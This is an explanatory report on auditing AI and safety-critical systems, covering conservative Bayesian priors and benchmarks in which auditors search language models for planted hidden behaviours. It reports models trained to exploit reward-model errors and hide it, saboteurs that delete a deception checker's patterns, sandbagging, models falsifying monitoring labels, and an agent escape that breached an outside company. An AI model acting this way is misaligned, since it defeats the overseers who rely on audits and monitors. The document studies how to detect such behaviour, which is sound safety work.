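### Stating only the defensible part of a prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have some reason to trust a system before testing it, but not enough to specify a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that assessors often complete the prior with a mathematically convenient curve. This does little harm when there are plenty of data, but when tests have produced few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an arbitrary curve can determine whether a system seems safe.

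Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose developers aim for a fatality rate of at most t per mile, and an assessor has prior confidence θ that they have achieved it. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most b, which is a weaker requirement than t. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

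θ(1 − t)^n / [θ(1 − t)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Under the worst prior, if the developers have succeeded, the rate is exactly t, the highest rate that counts as success, and if they have failed, it is just above b. A car that narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest to rule out, because one that crashed constantly would not have driven n miles without a fatality.

In their example, b is the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and t is 100 times lower. The table shows how many fatality-free miles it takes to claim with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

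| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with no prior | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million |

A strong prior therefore reduces the driving needed by about three quarters. But the assessor in this case was already 90 percent confident, and the 69 million miles only had to raise that to 95 percent. For an assessor who started at 10 percent, the same miles would guarantee a confidence of only 19 percent. Most of the final confidence depends on whether the initial 90 percent was justified.

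A single death greatly increases the number of miles this method requires. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with a 90 percent prior needs 3.88 billion miles, while one whose prior treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a car that met its target would have the lowest rate the technology allows, one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be so improbable for such a car that observing one is strong evidence that the car did not meet its target. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the developers' target, however many miles the car drives without a death, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

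The worst prior depends on the claim, so an auditor can't find it once and reuse it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for a different claim, that a system will handle a given number of future requests without failing. Suppose an auditor is 90 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 requests, and the system has passed 10,000 tests. If the auditor wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, the worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent of probability just above that rate. If the claim is that the next 10,000 requests will all succeed, the worst prior puts that 10 percent at about 8 failures in 100,000 requests, which is rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to cause trouble later. The auditor can then claim only an 88.1 percent chance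 that all 10,000 will succeed. Reusing the prior from the failure-rate claim would give 90.5 percent, which is too optimistic.

Wrong assumptions about the tests can have the same effect. These formulas assume that each test is independent of the others, but an auditor who sends a chatbot fifty versions of one question may learn little more than from sending just one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to systems that may be more or less likely to fail just after a failure. According to Salako and Muhammad, work on this model shows that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

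The test records may also leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. The paper shows that if the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to be cautious about which kind of failure occurred can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

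### When the audited company knows the prior

The systems discussed so far do not react to the auditor's beliefs. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that gives an auditor different answers than it gives its users. The paper compares this to the Dieselgate scandal, in which a car's computer detected that the car was on a test bench and reduced engine power to fake compliance with environmental rules. It also points out that regulators currently have to give platforms notice of an audit.

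The auditor in their study wants to know whether a classifier gives positive decisions to two groups at the same rate. They define the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect to see, which in effect gives every other model a weight of zero. The auditor checks whether the platform's answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in this set.

If the platform knows the set, it can always pass by picking a fair model from it and giving that model's answers. The set must contain a fair model, because otherwise the auditor would know the platform was unfair without asking it anything. A bigger or better public dataset doesn't help the auditor, since the platform can use it too.

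Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose that auditors collect labelled data and keep them private. Suppose an auditor has records of 100 loan applicants, 50 from each of two groups, and knows that 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second repaid. A platform that approves exactly those people has an approval gap of 20 percentage points. To hide the gap, the platform must change at least ten answers, for example by approving ten more people in the second group. An auditor who tolerates 15 disagreements with the records will accept these answers, while one who tolerates eight will notice the manipulation.

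The auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the records themselves are perfectly fair. Any unfairness in the platform's model is then an error, and in the paper's mathematical model, moving the answers towards fairness never moves them further from the records. At the other extreme, detection is certain if the closest fair answers are only just within the auditor's tolerance.

The formula they give for cases between these extremes appears to contain a sign error. With two applicants, and records whose distance from fairness is half the auditor's tolerance, it gives a detection probability of 116 percent. Reworking the geometry with the sign changed gives about 6 percent. With 1,000 applicants, the corrected formula gives 98 percent even when the distance is only a tenth of the tolerance.

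That high figure also depends on the assumption that all models within the auditor's tolerance are equally likely. With 1,000 answers, nearly all such models disagree with the records almost as much as the auditor allows, so a platform using one has little room for manipulation. A platform with a more accurate model has more room.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first was Minnesota census records, which the models used to predict whether someone had a job, and the researchers compared results by race. The second was celebrity photographs, from which a small neural network predicted features such as whether the person was smiling, and they compared results by gender. To simulate a dishonest platform, they applied four published methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see.

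These manipulations hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and could hide the whole gap in almost every case. The researchers then set the auditor's tolerance to the error rate of the best model they could train for each task, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. With enough examples, the platform could no longer hide any unfairness in the smile predictions. It could still hide some in the predictions of high cheekbones and in the employment predictions made by two types of model.

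The tolerance in this experiment is so strict that an honest platform would exceed it if its model were slightly less accurate than the best one, although the theory assumes that honest platforms always pass. Loosening the tolerance would protect such platforms but also give dishonest ones more room to hide unfairness.

### The least an auditor has to assume

Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, includes this work and examines more generally how little an auditor needs to assume beyond the system's answers. It treats each assumption as a way of building a prior, so we can compare assumptions by the models they exclude.

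An auditor who collected a platform's answers before announcing the audit can exclude every model that disagrees with them. An auditor who knows that the platform uses decision trees can exclude every other type of model. But if the declared type can fit any data, knowing it doesn't narrow down the model's possible answers, and no strategy does better than random sampling. An auditor with labelled data can exclude models that are too inaccurate, but how much this helps depends on the task. Godinot suggests that a platform can hide unfairness in label noise, meaning disagreement about the right labels. People mostly agree about whether someone is smiling, but not about how high cheekbones have to be to count as "high".

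A prior that excludes too much may also lead the auditor to accuse an honest platform whose model was not in the expected set. So the set has to include an honest platform's model and still be small enough to rule out most manipulations.

Some information lets the auditor take less on trust. Cryptographic methods can let a platform prove that its answers are genuine, but Godinot describes them as intrusive and says they have yet to be adopted. An auditor can also check later whether the platform has replaced its model, by asking selected questions again and comparing the answers with the earlier ones. Godinot found that most published methods for recognising a model this way did no better than a simple baseline.

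All this applies only to an auditor who already knows what to measure. A problem-agnostic auditor can't collect labelled examples of a fault that nobody has identified, so their prior has to come from somewhere else.

### Where a prior for a new system could come from

*Past incidents* are an obvious source for an auditor's prior, since a fault in one system may occur in another. But incident records cover only what people noticed and reported. Goyal and colleagues discuss a case in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them too narrowly to include this breach. Three outside researchers investigated it for six days, but they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.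 Future auditors will therefore know more about those questions than about anything else that may have gone wrong.

Earlier models provide more data, but using that data requires an assumption about how the new model differs from the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how the amount of testing needed depends on the assessor's confidence in such an assumption. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was enough to claim that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no road tests. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a fatality, and at 80 percent, about 170 million.

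The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version met its target, but has only a belief about how the new version compares with the old one. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version weaken the case for the new one. They make it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and so more plausible that the new version is the less safe of the two.

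*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, is more pessimistic. It says that using data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component as evidence for a new one is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. The disagreement is mainly about the 99 percent. An engineer who replaces one part of a conventional program can often say what the change affects, but retraining a neural network may change its behaviour anywhere.

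*Theory* can also support a prior. Trained networks tend to learn simple functions, but this gives little guidance about triggers with no short description. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying less on understanding the learned component. A self-driving car can have a separate safety system, such as one that brings it to a stop, and this system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor can then ask what share of similar systems, verified in the same way, proved free of safety faults after long use. An AI agent could have similarly simple safeguards, such as a limit on which files it can delete, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot that gives false advice.

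If none of these sources is sufficient, auditors have to rely on expert judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to put numbers on that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues took seven independent claims from an argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. All seven had to be true for that part of the argument to hold. To be 95 percent confident that they were, experts would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts could justify such figures, especially for claims about the future, and a complete safety case contains many more than seven claims. They add that several different arguments for the same claim might make the requirement easier to meet.

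They also tried replacing the human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds. Outsiders can more easily reproduce these estimates and see the reasoning behind them. But the estimates can still be wrong, and if the models learned from similar data, they may make similar errors.

### Failures that nobody expects

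The main objection to relying on priors is that they give little weight to unknown misbehaviour, which is what the auditor is looking for. Every source above draws on failures that someone has already seen or imagined, so using these sources could direct tests away from the failures that matter most.

Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that methods that help detect known failures may not help detect new ones. They trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four large language models, then tested them on types of lie that had not appeared in training. On these lies, giving the detectors access to more of a model's internal layers did not always help, though larger detectors still did better.

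An auditor can reserve part of the budget for faults that seem unlikely. In the coding assistant example, the 800/200 split lowers the overall chance of finding the fault by about three percentage points under the prior, but gives the auditor a one in three chance of finding it if the assistant deletes files. The split is better overall if the true chance of a leak is below 83 percent, which is only slightly below the prior's 90 percent.

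Reserving a budget is good protection against giving a known fault too little weight, but weak protection against a rare fault that nobody has thought of. Those 200 tests are effective because the auditor knew that file deletion was possible and knew how to test for it. If nobody has thought of the fault, the reserved tests have to cover a very broad range of inputs. If they trigger the fault at a rate of once in 100,000 tests, 200 tests have only a 0.2 percent chance of finding it.

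Another reply is to use several auditors with different priors. Suppose each auditor's list of suspected faults includes the real one 70 percent of the time, and each test has a one in 500 chance of exposing the fault if it is on the list and no chance otherwise. One auditor with 1,000 tests then succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Two auditors with 500 tests each succeed about 69 percent of the time if their lists are independent, because only 9 percent of faults are missing from both. If they have the same list, they succeed about 61 percent of the time, the same as one auditor running all 1,000 tests.

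The auditors therefore have to differ in what they overlook. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders who trained in the same field and use the same tools may still share some of those blind spots.

Users' expectations may differ most from the developer's. Godinot notes that users have made most of the recent discoveries of harmful behaviour by algorithms. They try a far wider range of inputs than any team of auditors, but they usually find a fault only after it has affected someone.

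## How general-purpose audits perform on models with planted behaviours

Researchers plant a behaviour in a language model and record how often auditors who don't know what it is can find it. This measures how well audits detect faults, whereas users' reports show only which faults people eventually noticed.

### Human teams and automated investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a reply can score well even if people dislike it. The language model learned from documents that described 52 supposed errors of this kind, such as high scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit the errors and conceal that it was doing so.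 Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

This was a demanding test, because an auditor who noticed only chocolate in strange places would not have found the objective. But four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer.

Two of the techniques in the original study prompted the model in ways its concealment training had not covered. One made the model write the user's next message, and it revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples. The other had the model continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, and it did so in 11.4 percent. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open model Llama 3.3 70B,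 using a somewhat different training method. They ran each technique 100 times, and both almost always failed. For the first technique, this is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because even with a true success rate of 1.2 percent, all 100 attempts would fail about 30 percent of the time. At its original rate, the second would have succeeded about 11 times. How easily an auditor can find an objective therefore depends on how the model acquired it, as well as on what the objective is.

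Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the rebuilt model exploited quite different errors, for example by quoting a country's population unprompted or by recommending films. They don't know whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic gave the original game to an investigator agent, a language model instructed to find out what is wrong with another model. The agent could chat with that model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another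 agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

If the runs were independent and the pooling agent always recognised the right answer, four runs would succeed 43 percent of the time and twenty runs 94 percent. A 42 percent success rate from many runs suggests that the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or that the pooling agent missed correct answers.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a human then had to review. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that the researchers named, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it 88 percent of the time. The three agents faced different models, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the agent that was told what to look for did best.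 The researchers had also used the Marks game while developing the investigator, which may have inflated its score.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

None of these results shows how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work. The training examples came from a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic, with those instructions removed before training. The harmless models were the starting version and a copy trained on documents about how Claude should behave.

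An automated agent built on Petri, the tool that uses one language model to invent scenarios for testing another, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

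In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked other models' outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the program searched for, so the program would no longer detect anything.

With only five models, the result is compatible with a wide range of error rates. A method that catches 37 percent of saboteurs would catch all three about 5 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flags 77 percent of benign models would clear both about 5 percent of the time.

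Without Bowman, the automated agent would have identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out, and those models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. A few high scores barely change an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 9 for concern, while the others average 3, the average for all of them is 3.06. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

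An auditor could have identified all three saboteurs from the automated agent's averages if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models were more erratic, and general bad behaviour in all five models hid the difference between the saboteurs and the benign models. An auditor who looks for anything unusual therefore has to choose a standard of comparison, and that choice changed the result here.

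The saboteur models did not try to evade an audit, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that sabotage only by doing slightly worse work than they could to be much harder to detect, because each poor result looks like an honest mistake. The auditor also knew that the audit was about sabotage, and one of the automated scores measured sabotage of Anthropic specifically. The audit was therefore more targeted at sabotage than its broad range of scenarios suggests.

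### AuditBench's 56 models

*AuditBench* compared auditing tools on many more models. It used 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output when it believes it is producing training data.

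The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 40,000 documents that described it or on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. To teach concealment, they either trained the model on replies that did not reveal the behaviour or used a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. According to the *AuditBench* announcement of March 2026, KTO reduced the share of replies to probing questions in which models admitted to their behaviour from about 51 percent to about 2 percent for models trained on documents, and from about 9 percent to about 1 percent for models trained on conversations.

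The auditor was an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting its tools' output, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess captured the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

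Allowing ten guesses makes success much easier. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could submit any ten without running a test and succeed 71 percent of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool in the study. The agent didn't have the list, but this shows how much a good prior could contribute to the score. The score also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a successful audit can include up to nine.

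| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
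| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without conversation formatting, so the model may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. On its own, it didn't help, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The version that helped has a helper model write up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

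The helper's advantage comes partly from running more tests. The 25,000-token limit applied to what the agent wrote, so one short request could start 100 tests, while an agent using ordinary chat had to write each message itself. The averaging theorem compares auditors who run the same number of distinct tests, so it doesn't imply that these two should perform equally well.

Steering towards honesty adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it writes. The researchers computed the pattern from the difference between honest and dishonest replies. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. An auditor can therefore do worse with a tool than without it, even when ordinary chat is available.

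### Why the way of planting matters

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, and in 82.6 percent on those trained with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0 percent, which implies about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. *AuditBench* links the tool's strength to the format of the training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce their contents when asked to continue a document. Auditors can therefore use the tool without assuming which behaviour is present, but its success depends on how the model acquired that behaviour.

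Testing the tools only on the easiest models would have greatly overstated how well they work. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, it succeeded in 22.2 percent. In that group, nine of the twelve additional sets of tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

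White-box tools followed the same pattern. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the weaker concealment training, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

This is weak evidence against giving auditors white-box access, because the agent often failed to use what the tools revealed, a problem *AuditBench* calls the "tool-to-agent gap". For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests it could see. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were closely related to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

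In other cases, a tool made a large difference. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It did so in eight runs with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a language model that describes another model's activations in words), and 15 with text completion and a helper.

An auditor can find a trigger without guessing it, as happened with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. When the helper had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment training. It rarely found the behaviour using ordinary chat. The technique relies on the model having learned what its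 training conversations looked like, and the averaging theorem assumes the auditor lacks that kind of information.

### Petri and the tie between methods

The comparison between Petri and ordinary chat looks most like the tie in the averaging theorem. Before each investigation, Petri had held about 318 conversations with the model, based on 106 standard scenarios. The agent could read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations and could still chat with the model. Each behaviour appeared in four models, so each set of tools had 64 chances to find it.

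| Behaviour | Ordinary chat | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Both together | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Averaged over these two behaviours, the methods perform almost equally well. An auditor choosing between them should prefer Petri only if agreeing with mistaken users accounts for more than 49 percent of the prior. As in the theorem, which method is better depends on the weights assigned to the possible faults.

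The near-tie is partly a coincidence, because *AuditBench* chose these two behaviours to show that the methods have different strengths. On the other 12, the overall percentages imply that ordinary chat succeeded in about 241 of 768 runs and Petri in about 199. The gap between the best and worst sets of tools is more than 35 points. The theorem allows such gaps because 14 behaviours chosen by people are nothing like a class closed under permutation, in which relabelling the inputs of any system gives another equally likely system.

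Petri's losses in AuditBench also have a different cause from the ties in the theorem. Auditors tie in the theorem because the results so far contain no information about where to look next, but the AuditBench agent received relevant information and misused it. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many probes as agents that only chatted, and half of them spent those probes on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries of one model clearly described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the agent interpreted this as flattery and missed the behaviour.

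Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours are related to that. Any choice of tests reflects a guess about which misbehaviours are likely, and this guess fitted the benchmark badly. The same kind of scenario suited Anthropic's saboteurs much better. Petri's 30.9 percent therefore measures how well its default scenarios match these 14 behaviours, and different scenarios might give a very different figure.

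### Auditors that learn from examples

The tools described so far leave the auditor to interpret the evidence. Another approach is to train a language model to report directly what another model has learned. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The usual training consists of conversations about activations, classification tasks, and predicting the text that comes before or after the activations. None of this requires planted behaviours, so finding one tests whether the skill transfers.

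In one example, a model had learned to make users guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word, "tree". Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could handle unfamiliar tasks, and that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved them. In AuditBench, an activation oracle was one of the two best white-box tools, and on the easiest group of models it beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

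These results can be hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle might reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. An auditor who already had the text would learn nothing new about the model. The paper also criticises two of the three parts of the usual oracle training, and predicts that most future improvement will come from replacing the task of predicting nearby text.

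Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained on planted behaviours directly. They started with a base model M and planted a known behaviour in each of many copies. Let Δᵢ be the change to the weights that plants behaviour i. They then looked for a single further change A, the "introspection adapter", that would make every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The training minimises

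−E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where x is a question such as whether the model does anything unusual, y is a correct description of behaviour i, and the average runs over all the copies and questions. A second stage of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones. The planted behaviours fell into eight categories and covered 682 models, which included models that downplayed fire risks, models that mentioned tidal pools in any context and models that made mistakes only when asked to correct spelling.

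An AuditBench agent with an introspection adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. These figures appear to predate a correction to AuditBench, after which text completion with a helper model scores 58.0 percent, so the adapter may no longer have much of a lead. The transfer is still impressive, because the adapter produced a correct description of the planted behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though its own training included none of AuditBench's behaviours, document training or concealment training.

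Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that behaved normally in plain text but answered harmful requests written in a secret code. An auditor who sends ordinary messages would almost never trigger this behaviour. With the adapter attached, a program summarised the models' answers. In 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models, it identified that the model no longer refused harmful requests. The code never appeared in its summaries, so an auditor would learn that something was wrong but not how to trigger it.

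Answers from the rebuilt version of the Marks model revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model errors with the adapter and only two without it. They never included the objective that connected the errors. The adapter was trained on models with one main behaviour each, and the answers it produced described the errors separately.

Ten detection methods had failed to reliably identify the deliberately underperforming models in the sandbagging experiment. With a version of the adapter attached, two of those models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of replies, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't underperform. An auditor could tell the two groups apart by asking many times, but only if harmless models reliably stay near 15.8 percent. The adapter also failed to describe correctly how the two models underperformed.

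The skill transfers much less well to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, even when training is more varied. On a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, adapters trained on one category of behaviour correctly described new examples of the kinds used in the experiment's training in 20.5 percent of replies. With seven categories, this rose to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench's behaviours, which were of unfamiliar kinds, the rate rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five, then stopped improving.

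The adapter also learns from its training examples which behaviours to expect. Adding 100 models with benign behaviours, such as acting as a safety-conscious medical expert, to its training set reduced correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. Shenoy and colleagues think the harmless examples taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviour. The adapter also often reports behaviours from its training when a model has none of them, and it does this most with the base model. The auditor therefore still has to test whatever the adapter reports.

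Adapters can also reveal some faults that were in a model before anyone started planting behaviours, but less reliably than faults added later. To test this, the researchers used two AuditBench models as base models and trained new adapters on them without mentioning their existing faults. With the adapters, the models described those faults in 8 and 10 percent of replies, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the same faults were planted afterwards. Without an adapter, the rate was zero.

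### What carries over to faults nobody planted

Most of these auditors knew there was something to find, and a wrong guess had no consequences. In a real audit, a wrong guess could lead a developer to delay a release over harmless oddities. Only the saboteur experiment also required the auditor to recognise benign models, and it included two.

People also chose planted behaviours that they could describe in a sentence and demonstrate thousands of times. AuditBench checked that every model showed its behaviour clearly in suitable scenarios. None of its 56 models has a fault that appears once in a million conversations with no recognisable theme, so the 58.0 percent success rate does not measure how well audits find the faults for which the theoretical limits are most severe. AuditBench also tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, which might make the scores somewhat too high.

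Fine-tuning, the short additional training that plants a behaviour, may leave traces that ordinary training does not. *AuditBench* discusses work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations. A language model that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could identify the subject much more accurately than one that only questioned the model. For some models trained on documents, simple tools could recover the documents' content. A fault that develops gradually over months of varied training might leave no such concentrated trace, and the developer might have no earlier version without the fault to compare.

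Planted behaviours are in some ways harder to find than ordinary faults. AuditBench's models were trained to conceal their planted behaviours, while many ordinary faults are mistakes that a model does not try to hide. Auditors might therefore detect real faults at a higher rate than they detected the planted behaviours.

The AuditBench project uncovered a fault that the researchers had not planted. They had a language model search 11,060 transcripts from the investigations for strange behaviour other than the planted kind, and this led them to models that finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in 2,240 transcripts, or about 20 percent, and all but five came from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced the fault to an error in the training data. On average, 11.2 percent of the KTO examples contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply.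 They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In a test on the worst model, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the few still flagged were false alarms.

This audit was problem-agnostic, since nobody had told the reviewing model what to look for, and it succeeded. But the fault was very common and obvious to anyone reading a transcript. The reviewing model also flagged other strange behaviours, none of which the researchers could reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further samples. The samples don't show whether these were false alarms or real faults too rare to reproduce.

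Audits have found other faults that nobody planted.

| Fault | Who noticed it, and how |
|---|---|
| AuditBench models writing the user's next message | A language model reviewing old transcripts |
| A benign model in the saboteur experiment giving a false report while monitoring another system | The human auditor, reading Petri's transcripts |
| Claude 4's tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss" | Anthropic's red-teaming agent, in open-ended conversations |

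The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also discovered the "spiritual bliss" state in a real model, so its success on planted behaviours carried over to some extent. But its success rate on the real model can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many faults that model had. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, and Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Outside auditors can therefore add something even when a developer has extensive tests of its own.

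Developers have since reported more serious misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies of frontier models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers. The Hugging Face breach that Goyal and colleagues discuss began during a test and harmed an outside company.

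How people noticed an incident determines what it shows about audits. If auditors tested for the fault and passed the model, the incident is evidence against their method. If no audit had tested that kind of situation, the incident shows a gap in coverage, and a better method applied to the same scenarios might not have helped. If an auditor or a monitor discovered the behaviour, the incident counts as a success, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it without knowing how many similar faults went unnoticed.
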